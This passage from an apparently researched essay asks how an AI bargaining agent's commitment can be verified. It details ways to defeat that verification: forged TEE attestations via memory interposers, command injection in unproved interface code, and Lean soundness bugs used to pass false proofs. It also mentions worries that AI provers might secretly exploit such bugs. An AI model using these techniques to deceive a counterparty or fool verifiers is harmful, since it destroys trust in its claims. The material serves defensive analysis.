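Even on a perfect machine, the five-line haggling program depends on other code to turn the bytes from the network into a number *x* and to turn "accept *x*" into a signed message. If A's proof covers only the five lines, this other code is a good place for A to hide a way out of the commitment.

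In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research systems keep copies of data on several servers, and each has a machine-checked proof. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which were the main subject of the proofs.

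A could bluff by using a bug like one found in Verdi. The servers used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't stop users from putting line breaks inside a command, so a user could send one request that the server carried out as two. Suppose the code around A's proved program copies a comment from each offer into the signed answer. The agent could send an offer whose comment contains a line break followed by "accept 50", and the signed answer would include an acceptance that the proved program never gave.

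One of IronFleet's verification tools reported success whenever the underlying theorem prover crashed, so even a program that asserted a falsehood passed. B's software should treat a crash as a rejection, since A might send a proof designed to cause one. IronFleet's specification also didn't require the servers to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that removes duplicates, and the system still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known of this gap and didn't regard it as a bug.

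Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They cautioned against comparing bug totals between verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have far more users. In a mailing-list reply, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) argued that the fair comparison is with systems that developers checked by other methods at the same cost. The study can't support that comparison, but its evidence about where the bugs were doesn't depend on it.

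### Does verification only move the risk?

Proofs may just push errors into the parts nobody has proved. Anjana Rajan makes the related point in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that each component may behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

The usual reply is that the remaining risk is smaller and that people know where to look for it. Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs in interface code that is typically a few hundred lines long, and their tests detect 13 of the 16. They found no bugs in the connecting layer of IronFleet, which had the least unproved code of the three systems. They also point out that a verified component can fail only if the code contains an error and the specification or the tools contain a matching one that hides it. In seL4, the assembly and boot code come to about 1,500 lines, which B's experts could examine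 in full, whereas nobody could examine all of Linux.

This reply is convincing as long as A can attack only with software in the agent's compartment. A can use a published list of assumptions to look for weaknesses, but B can also use it to refuse machines with unverified drivers or old kernel versions.

The assurance from seL4's proofs is much weaker if A has the machine in its own building. A can then load a different kernel or tamper with the memory. The proofs assume that A does neither, but those two actions cover almost everything A would want to do. More proofs about seL4 wouldn't help B here, because A might not be running seL4.

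## How can the counterparty know that the proved program is running and that the agent cannot act around it?

A runs the commitment program on its own machine, so it can send B one program with a valid proof and answer B's offers with another that accepts 50. The proof doesn't cover the program A is running.

B can get evidence that the proved program is running in several ways. A's processor can sign a statement about the program it has loaded, someone other than A can run the program, or a public blockchain can run it. The harder problem is that A could still make the deal by another route, even if the evidence about the program is perfect.

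### A signed statement from the processor

Many server processors can set up a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of memory that the processor protects from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Intel's SGX protects a single program this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is an operating system and its programs.

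*Remote attestation* is a signed statement by the hardware about which program it is running. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes how it generally works. For a commitment program, the steps would be:

1. A loads the program into a TEE, and the processor computes a *measurement*, a short fingerprint of what it loaded. Any change to the program changes the measurement.
2. The program generates a signing key and keeps the secret half. It puts the public half into the attestation report, along with a random number that B has just sent, so that A can't reuse an old report.
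3. The processor signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret inside the chip.
4. B uses the chip maker's certificates to check that the attestation key belongs to a genuine chip. B then compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the binary whose proof it checked.

If everything matches, only the proved program has the private key that pairs with the public key in the report, so B should believe an answer only if it was signed with that private key. If A replaces the program, the new one doesn't have the private key.

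Tying answers to the key matters because B may not be talking to the machine it checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. None of them stopped an attacker from letting a client check a legitimate server and then diverting the client's data to a malicious one. B is less exposed to this attack than most clients because its offers needn't be secret and the malicious server can't produce the program's signature.

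### From the measurement back to the source code

If A's proof is about the binary, as in proof-carrying code, B can compute the fingerprint of the file it checked. If the proof is about source code, B has to compile the source and get the same file as A. This requires a *reproducible* build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit.

Many builds aren't reproducible, because compilers and packaging tools write dates, folder names or the order of files into the binary. Developers can hold these details constant and publish the exact version of every tool. B, or an outsider that B trusts, can then repeat the build and compare the results. A match shows that the binary was built from the source, though it wouldn't reveal a rigged compiler like Thompson's.

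With TDX or SEV-SNP, B also has to reproduce and trust the operating system inside the virtual machine. SGX suits a five-line program better, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is dropping it for TDX. If B can't do all this work, it could use a service like the one Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara (2025) propose, which checks the attributes of attested programs and stores its endorsements for others to look up. B would then have to trust that service too.

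### Attacks that cost less than $1,000

Attestation assumes that A can't extract secrets from its own machine or change what the TEE contains. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that do one or both by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. A fourth followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Processors | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
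|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel third-generation Xeon with SGX, and AMD with SEV-SNP, using DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Read and changed protected memory on Intel, and falsified attestation on AMD |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel third-generation Xeon with SGX, using DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD Zen 5, using newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key on Intel, and a program's signing keys on AMD |
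| DDRop (2026) | Intel with TDX or SGX, and AMD with SEV-SNP, using DDR5 memory | $159 | Made an altered virtual machine pass attestation on TDX |

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives the costs of the first two, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) gives the Xeon generations. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped to build Battering RAM, the attack leaves no trace, so B couldn't discover it by inspecting the machine afterwards.

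The 2025 attacks work because these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically every time, so an observer can recognize it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier chips for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server chips protect up to a terabyte.

With a stolen attestation key, A can sign a report containing any measurement, on any computer, without using a TEE. B would see a valid report about the proved program while A ran a different one. Chuang and colleagues tried such forgeries on real systems. They showed that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum ecosystem that processes millions of dollars a month, could trade ahead of users without detection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, so A could make false claims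 about the hardware that runs its AI.

A might be able to cheat without forging anything. It could run the proved program, give B a genuine report, then copy the program's key and sign for 50. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys on AMD's chips from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though its signing code performs the same steps whatever the key is.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which A has on its own machine. A successful bluff gains A 10 units. If 10 units are worth much more than the equipment and skilled labor the attack needs, B shouldn't rely on an attestation from a machine in A's building.

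Both makers replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and no protection against changed or replayed data. It did not plan to list the flaws in the public vulnerability catalog. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing chips with an update. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation.

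This position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company to guard its servers. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, many projects use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. B has even more reason to avoid trusting the operator, because the operator is B's opponent.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) showed that an attacker can start a virtual machine containing any backdoor and replace its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate one. The processor then puts a valid signature on a report containing the false measurement. The attack works even in TDX's stronger protection mode.

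Two other attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP need only software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one that lets the software that manages virtual machines change their memory or forge valid reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. So A may be able to cheat without opening the server's case.

### Keeping the machine out of A's hands

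B could require A to run the program in somebody else's data center, but an ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is or who operates it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes that a machine's owner, or somebody who can vouch for the owner, sign a statement linking the machine's identity number to the owner's name. B would then compare that number with the one in the attestation.

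Sakurai's version works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about five milliseconds to the check. It also catches a report that A forges with a key from its own machine, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's chip, which the data center hasn't endorsed. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a joint registry of chips and their locations. Its members may visit a machine and vote on additions to the registry.

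B then has to trust the data center's owner to guard the machine. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a neutral host with no incentive to attack either side, and suggests cloud companies. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who might still gain access, including rogue technicians, anyone who tampers with a server on its way to the data center, and governments that compel the owner to let them in. If A is a state, B should therefore prefer a data center outside A's territory. The host should also control the software that manages the virtual machines, because software attacks remain possible if A controls it.

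### Letting somebody else run the program

A neutral third party could also run the program without any special hardware. A would give the third party the program and the only key that can sign for A. The third party would check that the program is the one B approved, run it on B's offers, and sign only the deals the program accepts.

This requires trusting the third party to be honest. A would pay up to 10 units for a false assurance that gets it 60 instead of 50. To make bribery harder, A could split the key among five companies so that any three together can sign. A would then have to bribe three companies to get a signature for 50.

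If B ran the program itself, it would know what was running, as in the original version of proof-carrying code. But A can't safely put its signing key on B's machine, because B could copy the key and sign a deal that gives A nothing. A could instead sign a promise in advance to accept any offer of at least 60, which B could use without A's help. B could then be sure that A would accept 60, but not that A would refuse less, because A could still sign a deal for 50.

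### Running the program on a public blockchain

On a blockchain such as Ethereum, thousands of computers run the same programs and agree on the results. A commitment there would work as follows:

1. A publishes the compiled program as a contract at a public address.
2. B downloads the bytecode from that address and checks A's proof against it.
3. B sends an offer to the contract.
4. The network's computers run the contract on the offer and record the answer. B can run it too, and compare.

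B doesn't need an attestation because the contract's code and outputs are public. If the proof is about the source code, B can use a reproducible build to check that the source compiles to the deployed bytecode. A proof about the bytecode is safer, though, because a compiler bug like Vyper's can make the bytecode behave differently from the source.

B still has to trust the people who keep the network running. On Ethereum, these *validators* deposit money that they can lose if they sign conflicting records. Even honest validators might not process B's offer before the deadline if the network is busy. Users can also agree to change the rules, as most of Ethereum's users did in 2016 to take back the money an attacker had drained from a contract called The DAO.

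B also has to make sure that the contract can't change. Many contracts forward each request to a second contract that the owner can replace, as in the upgrade mechanisms of the Solidity contest. A proof about the first contract alone wouldn't cover that replacement, so A has to prove that the decision never depends on code that A can replace.

A contract can't keep a signing key secret, because all its data is public. But it can hold digital money directly and pay it out by its own rules, so A doesn't need a secret key to commit that money.

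### The program must control something the deal needs

Suppose B is 99% sure that A runs the proved program, but also thinks there is an 85% chance that A can make the deal another way, such as through a second account, a human manager, or a copy of the agent. The chance that the commitment is real is 0.99 × 0.15, or about 15%. That is below the 20% at which B should concede, so B does better by holding out, which gets it about 43 units on average, compared with 40 for conceding.

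Better evidence about the program would hardly help A. Even if B were certain that A runs it, the chance that the commitment is real would rise only to 15%.

Now suppose the 100 units are in an account that pays out only with signatures from both A's key and B's key, and only the proved program can use A's key. A's manager or any number of copies of the agent can offer B an even split, but they can't release the money. If B holds out, both sides get nothing, so B should concede.

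B also has to read the account's rules. If the account splits the money equally when the deadline passes, B can refuse every offer and wait for its 50. If the account returns the money to its previous owners, A and B can start a new negotiation. The commitment binds only if A loses the deal whenever the negotiation fails, even if it fails only because the program crashed. A may not want to take that risk.

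Even if the program holds the only key to the account, A has other money. B could tell A's manager that it will accept 40 from the account only if A also pays it 10 from other funds. The program would still have accepted no less than 60, but A would end up with 50 after the side payment. A has a reason to agree because it would otherwise get nothing.

A could prevent this by placing a deposit with a third party, who pays it to B if B proves that A made a side payment. B would always claim the deposit, leaving A with 50 minus the deposit, so A does better to refuse the side deal if the deposit is more than 50. But A could hide the payment by giving B a discount on something unrelated, and B might not be able to prove what the discount was for.

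### Promises that custody can't enforce

Whether control of an asset is enough depends on what A has promised.

| A's promise | What the program would have to control | Can custody enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| To pay B 40 if B accepts before the deadline | The 40 units | Yes |
| Not to release the 100 units from the account unless A gets at least 60 | The only key to the account | Yes, but A can still make side payments |
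| Not to give B a file unless B pays 60 for it | Every copy of the file | Only if A has kept no other copy |
| Not to do a job for B for less than 60 | Everybody who could do the job for A | Hardly ever |
| Never to negotiate with B again through another party | Everybody who might ever act for A | No |

If B wants an AI agent's work, a copy of the agent can do the work for 50 without using the original's account. Destroying the key wouldn't help, because the copy doesn't need it. The same is true of a company that can set up a subsidiary to do the job.

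Even if A promises never to negotiate through another party, B may not be able to tell whether a new party acts for A, and has no reason to complain if that party offers a better deal. Schelling's house buyer avoided this problem by betting with a third party, who has a reason to watch for a breach. A could similarly bet that it won't take less than 60 through anybody. If the third party would catch half of all such deals, A would have to stake more than 100 units for its expected loss to exceed the 50 it could get from an even split.

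## How far can the proof checker be trusted?

B believes A's claim only because a proof checker on B's machine accepted A's proof. The checker may have a *soundness bug*, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. A could then submit a faulty proof that its program never accepts less than 60, and the checker would accept it even though the program accepts 50.

The bug can be unrelated to bargaining. Suppose it lets A prove that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 10 gives 0 = 10, and adding 50 gives 50 = 60. A can then prove that 50 is at least 60, and therefore that a program that accepts 50 satisfies the floor clause. A can prove any other statement from the same contradiction.

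### Untrusted tools and one small checker

People seldom write out formal proofs step by step. In Lean, a user gives short instructions, such as "simplify this equation", and large programs turn them into a complete proof. These programs may contain errors, so a small separate program called the kernel checks every step of the finished proof. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that soundness therefore doesn't depend on the tools that built the proof. A faulty tool may fail to find a proof, but it can't make an invalid proof valid.

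Appel's foundational proof-carrying code used the same design. Chris Bailey, writing as ammkrn in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, describes Lean's checker as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. Bailey also wrote nanoda, an independent checker that is written in a different programming language and checks the same proofs.

Independent checkers are possible because a finished Lean proof is data. A can export it, and B can check it on another machine with any checker that reads the export format.

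Some proof assistants use an older design that doesn't store proofs. Only a few trusted functions, one for each rule of logic, can create a theorem, so every theorem must have come from them. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, prefers this design and compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. But stored proofs are worth keeping here because A has to send B something to check. Without a stored proof, B would normally have to run A's proof-building program alongside B's own checker.

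### Bugs that honest authors don't meet

Proof checkers have a history of soundness bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who verified a checker for Coq (now Rocq), wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Paulson traces a number of Rocq's soundness bugs to how its checker handles recursive functions defined case by case, and says Isabelle has had a few as well.

These bugs did little harm because people writing proofs in good faith seldom ran into them. One bug made Coq confuse the cases of a type with more than 256 cases. Hardly anybody needs such a type, but an A that knew of the bug would define one on purpose.

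The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which call for protection only against mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. B should treat every proof from A as malicious, whoever wrote it.

Breitner, who helps develop Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few soundness bugs in Lean for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI system told to prove a theorem might secretly exploit a bug instead. Breitner hasn't seen one do so unless somebody asked it to. This doesn't help B much, because A can ask an AI system to exploit a bug.

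An attack from January 2026 is an example of what A would look for. In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Hanson (2026) passed off a negative number, −4,294,967,296, as a natural number. Lean's checker then accepted that this number was neither at most 2⁶³ − 1 nor greater than 2⁶³ − 1. Hanson used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof also passed SafeVerify, a tool for checking submitted Lean proofs.

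### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar, a co-creator of CakeML, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's official checker and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's creator, de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers posted a fix one hour later.

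The bug involved how Lean defines types. A user can define a type by listing the ways to build its members. A family tree, for example, is a name and a list of smaller family trees. This type is *nested*, because it occurs inside another type, the list. To handle a nested type, Lean's checker builds a simpler auxiliary type and checks that instead. When it did this, it dropped any part of the definition that the data didn't use, without first checking that the part made sense.

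The dropped part of Kumar's proof contained a meaningless expression. The expression took a component out of some data as though the data were of a different type, much like the attack League found on Special J.

Nanoda did examine that part of the definition, but the old version had an unrelated bug. When an expression took a component out of a piece of data, nanoda didn't check that the expression named the right type. It therefore accepted the meaningless expression, which the official checker never examined.

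Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so the newest nanoda would have rejected the proof. De Moura writes that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

An honest author would not have run into the Lean bug, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary proofs catches the meaningless expression. To exploit the bug, an attacker has to write a program that sends the definition straight to the checker. That may be why the bug lasted so long. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, a public record of the flaw, lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected. The bug was fixed an hour after somebody reported it, but a bluffing A would not have reported it.

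Two routine tests wouldn't have helped B either. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Lean reported that the proof relied on no axioms. The standard tool for rechecking proofs also accepted it, because that tool reruns the official checker.

Forging a proof carries a risk for A, because B can keep the proof and might expose A years later by checking it again with better software. A flaw in a commitment program can pass for an honest mistake, but a program that sends a malformed definition straight to the proof checker is much harder to explain. This risk won't deter A if it expects never to meet B again.

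Paulson thinks the underlying mistake was to let the checker handle nested types at all. In Isabelle and similar systems, developers construct such types from a few basic axioms, so an error in the construction can't produce a contradiction. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or, as "the ultimate", Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. B could take this advice. Lean's rich types are useful for advanced mathematics, but the clauses about A's program need little more than arithmetic and sequences of messages.

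### What a deliberate search found

Lean had another soundness bug the same summer as the Collatz bug. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean's developers fixed it on July 22. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the checker. An attacker who can do that has cruder ways to cheat anyway, such as changing the checker's memory.

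Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking suspicious proofs. It builds the proof in a *sandbox*, an area that the code inside can't escape, then exports the proof and checks it outside. Hulin's bug doesn't work against comparator, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the Collatz bug does.

After the Collatz disproof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's checker for errors with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six errors that were fixed as a result. The *Lean 4.33.0* release notes (Lean Language Reference, 2026) classify three of the six as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible soundness bug. The table covers the known soundness bugs from July and early August.

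| Soundness bug | Could a forged proof pass comparator with only the official checker? | Could it also pass nanoda? |
|---|---|---|
| Hulin's bug | No | No |
| The Collatz bug | Yes | Only an outdated version |
| Selsam's search: the checker misjudged which types are statements | Yes | No |
| Selsam's search: two others | No | No |

De Moura published a second postmortem on August 24, after a wider hunt for soundness bugs.

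Paulson wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that the original checker had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every error from Selsam's search. This only partly answers Paulson, because Selsam was looking for errors in the checker, and nobody had tried to pass off a forged proof that used them. But B needs this kind of evidence to judge how nanoda would do against somebody who searches for errors.

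### Errors underneath the proof checker

A proof checker is a compiled program, so it can fail even if its source code is correct. In April 2026, three months before the Collatz report, Gopinathan found an error in Lean's *runtime*, the code that manages memory while Lean programs run.

Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan (writing as kirancodes) removed the proofs so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then told the agent to attack it. In more than 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime.

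When a program asks for *n* bytes of memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If *n* is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wraps around to a small number. For the largest possible *n*, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. When the program then reads in data, it writes that data past the end of the reserved memory. A 156-byte zip file was enough to trigger this.

Gopinathan didn't use the error to forge a proof. But in a checker, the overwritten memory might hold the record of what the checker has already accepted.

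A second error led directly to a false theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits found the error with GPT-5.6. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. If someone requests one byte at an extremely high position, the function's definition in Lean's logic gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text.

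To save time, Lean lets a proof run compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. Ilunga could therefore prove by logic that the piece was empty, then run the code to make Lean accept that the same piece contained "a truly marvelous proof". These two results contradict each other, which let Ilunga derive Fermat's Last Theorem.

Ilunga stresses that this was not a soundness bug in the checker. A proof that relies on running compiled code uses an extra axiom stating that the result is correct, and Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses. B can therefore refuse every proof with such an axiom. Lean's developers fixed the function within five days, but the compiler and its libraries are large and may well differ from the logic in other places.

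### Checkers with proofs of their own

A proof checker, like a compiler, can come with a proof that it is correct. Mario Carneiro has worked on this for several years in a project called lean4lean, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the work uncovered a soundness bug in Lean. When the Collatz bug appeared, the proof did not yet cover nested types, and lean4lean had the same bug because its code for them was copied from the official code. De Moura says that completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

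Looking for a quicker way, Breitner asked Claude on July 30 to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic. For example, whenever it replaced one expression with another, it would prove that both stood for the same set. This approach resembles translation validation. The checker worked on a good part of Mathlib, but constructing the extra proofs took too long, and Breitner gave it up.

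He then turned to proving a checker correct once and for all. The result is con-leche, which de Moura calls the first Lean checker written in Lean and proved consistent (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. When the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people who wanted to check it used con-leche.

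Lean's official checker verified the proof about con-leche, so the proof could be wrong if that checker has a soundness bug. But A has no influence over the proof, so the proof would exploit such a bug only by accident or because Claude cheated. Breitner's supervision matters for the risk of cheating, since Lean's manual counts unreviewed AI proofs as malicious. B can also check the proof with nanoda.

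A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still cause errors in con-leche. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. The two versions use different compilers and different code for very large numbers, so the same low-level error is unlikely to affect both.

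Since October 2026, Lean has included four proof checkers besides its official one: con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. One command rechecks a proof in a sandbox with the official checker, and a stricter setting adds the other four. The stricter setting also runs a version of the official checker that stops if something corrupts its memory, which would help against errors like the one Gopinathan found.

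### What the consistency proof assumes

The proof about con-leche shows that everything con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. A model assigns a set to every expression so that all the accepted theorems are true of those sets. No model can make 0 = 1 true, so con-leche never accepts a proof of it. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. If set theory contained a contradiction, anything about models could be proved in it, and the result would be worthless.

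The set theory in question is slightly stronger than ZFC, the standard list of axioms for sets, on which almost all of mathematics can be built. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC remains consistent after adding the axiom that there are infinitely many *strongly inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from below by the ordinary operations on sets. The axiom is needed because Lean sorts its types into an endless series of levels, each containing the ones below, and the model uses successive cardinals of this kind to make room for them.

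Bresolin and Mamino also show that Lean's logic can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when this extended set theory can. A's floor clause is such a statement, because A can encode each message as a number. So if B's checker implements Lean's logic correctly, B needs to trust only the extended set theory to believe A's proof.

Nobody can remove the assumption altogether. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. If S is "0 = 1", which is false, then "if S is provable, then S is true" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the system is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove that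 0 = 1.

Any proof that Lean's logic is consistent must assume something that Lean's logic can't prove. If a weaker system could prove it consistent, Lean could repeat the proof and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent logic as strong as Lean's.

B needn't worry much about this assumption. Mathematicians have worked with ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and if A found one, it could gain more than 10 units by using it elsewhere. As de Moura points out, the Collatz bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. A is far more likely to find another programming mistake than a contradiction.

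### Two checkers against one attacker

Suppose B uses two checkers, and each wrongly accepts 1 forged proof in 100. If their errors are independent, a forged proof chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both.

But A can download both checkers and try every trick for forging a proof before sending anything to B. Suppose there are 10,000 such tricks, and 100 of them work on each checker. A needs only one that works on both. On average, there will be 10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 such trick, and the chance that there is at least one is about 63%. The pair of checkers therefore fails 63% of the time against an A that searches, compared with 0.01% against an A that chooses a trick at random.

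Adding more checkers helps a lot if their errors are independent. With three checkers, the average number of tricks that fool them all is 0.01, so A finds one about 1% of the time.

The checkers' independence is doubtful, though. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its author had copied the official method, and programmers who work separately may still make mistakes on the same difficult features. A also doesn't need a single trick that works on every checker. Kumar's proof combined two tricks, one that used a gap in the official checker's checks and another that used an expression nanoda handled incorrectly. A can also wait until one checker has an unfixed bug, or hope that B hasn't installed the fix.

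B can choose checkers that have little in common. A good set might be the official checker, nanoda (which Bailey wrote in Rust), and con-leche (which has a consistency proof). Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection in which all are tested on the same examples.

It would also help to have a private checker that A has never seen. A can't test its forgery on it, so in the example above, a trick that fools all the public checkers has only about a 1% chance of fooling the private one. The chance is probably higher in practice, because a private checker may have trouble with the same features as the public ones. Writing a private checker has become much less work with AI.

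B can also reduce the number of tricks. For example, a proof about a short commitment program doesn't need to define new nested types, so B could reject any proof that does. That rule would have stopped the Collatz attack even if nobody had known about the bug.

### Testing a proof from somebody else

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains what to ask before trusting a theorem because Lean has checked it. The recipient should first compare the formal statement with the claim in words. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader might have assumed so. B avoids this problem by writing the formal statement.

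The recipient should then compile the code itself, not rely on a report that it compiles. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it. B shouldn't accept such a loan from A, because A could tamper with the machine. It is safer for B to announce a size limit in advance and reject anything larger.

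Compiling is also the most dangerous step, because Lean proofs can contain programs that run during compilation. A could include one that replaces B's proof checker with a program that approves everything. The Lean Language Reference warns that once an attacker has compromised the system, further checks are meaningless. B should compile A's proof only in a sandbox, as Xena did. Alternatively, B could ask A for the exported proof, which is only data, and never run A's code.

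Code that compiles may still contain a forged proof. The manual describes a series of tests, each of which catches some tricks that earlier tests miss.

| Test | What A could still do |
|---|---|
| Look for Lean's check marks next to the theorem | Leave a gap in an earlier proof that the theorem depends on, or add a false axiom |
| List the axioms that the theorem uses | Run a program that inserts an unproved theorem into Lean's records |
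| Recheck the stored proofs | Send a corrupted file that confuses the rechecking tool, or change how Lean reads the statement |
| Run comparator with several checkers | Exploit errors in every checker, in comparator or in its sandbox, or a mistake in B's statement |

According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, the list of axioms for a finished proof should include no axioms beyond the three that are standard in Lean's logic. If the list includes sorryAx, somebody left out part of the proof. Any other axiom means that A has assumed something extra.

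The same guide warns that Lean's syntax is extremely flexible. A could redefine a symbol such as ≥, so that "the program accepts *x* only if *x* ≥ 60" looks right on the screen but means something else. Comparator prevents this by having B write the statement in a separate file that A's code can't affect, then checking whether A's exported proof proves exactly that statement.

B should accept the proof only if every checker does, and should count a crash or running out of memory as a rejection. If the checkers disagree, B has probably found either a bug in one of them or an attempt to exploit one. De Moura has asked people to report such disagreements to Lean's developers, and B should keep rejecting the proof at least until they have explained this one.

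## What does it cost to produce and to check such a proof?

A has to pay to produce a proof, and B has to check it before the deadline. A binding demand for 60 earns A only 10 units more than an even split, so if proving the commitment costs more than that, A is better off splitting evenly.

### Person-years of work by hand

For most of the history of verified software, such proofs would have taken far too much work. The first version of CompCert took Leroy's team about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, with roughly five lines of proof for each line of the compiler.

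seL4 cost more. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, reported that they had spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel, and about 20 proving that its C code does what the specification requires. Nine of the 20 went into general tools and libraries. The proof came to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. The team expected a second kernel of the same sort to need about 6 person-years of proving.

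Much of this work went into invariants like *d* ≥ 60. seL4 has more than 150 of them, and they took 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of the proof. An invariant about one part of the kernel's data takes a lot of work because the team has to show that every operation preserves it, including operations that have nothing to do with that data.

For the same reason, the effort of changing a proved program depends more on how closely the change is tied to the rest of the program than on its size. When the seL4 team added a system call that bundles several existing ones, updating the proof took less than a week. Adding a new type of capability changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke so many invariants that the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof. A can reduce this effort by letting very little of its program touch the demand.

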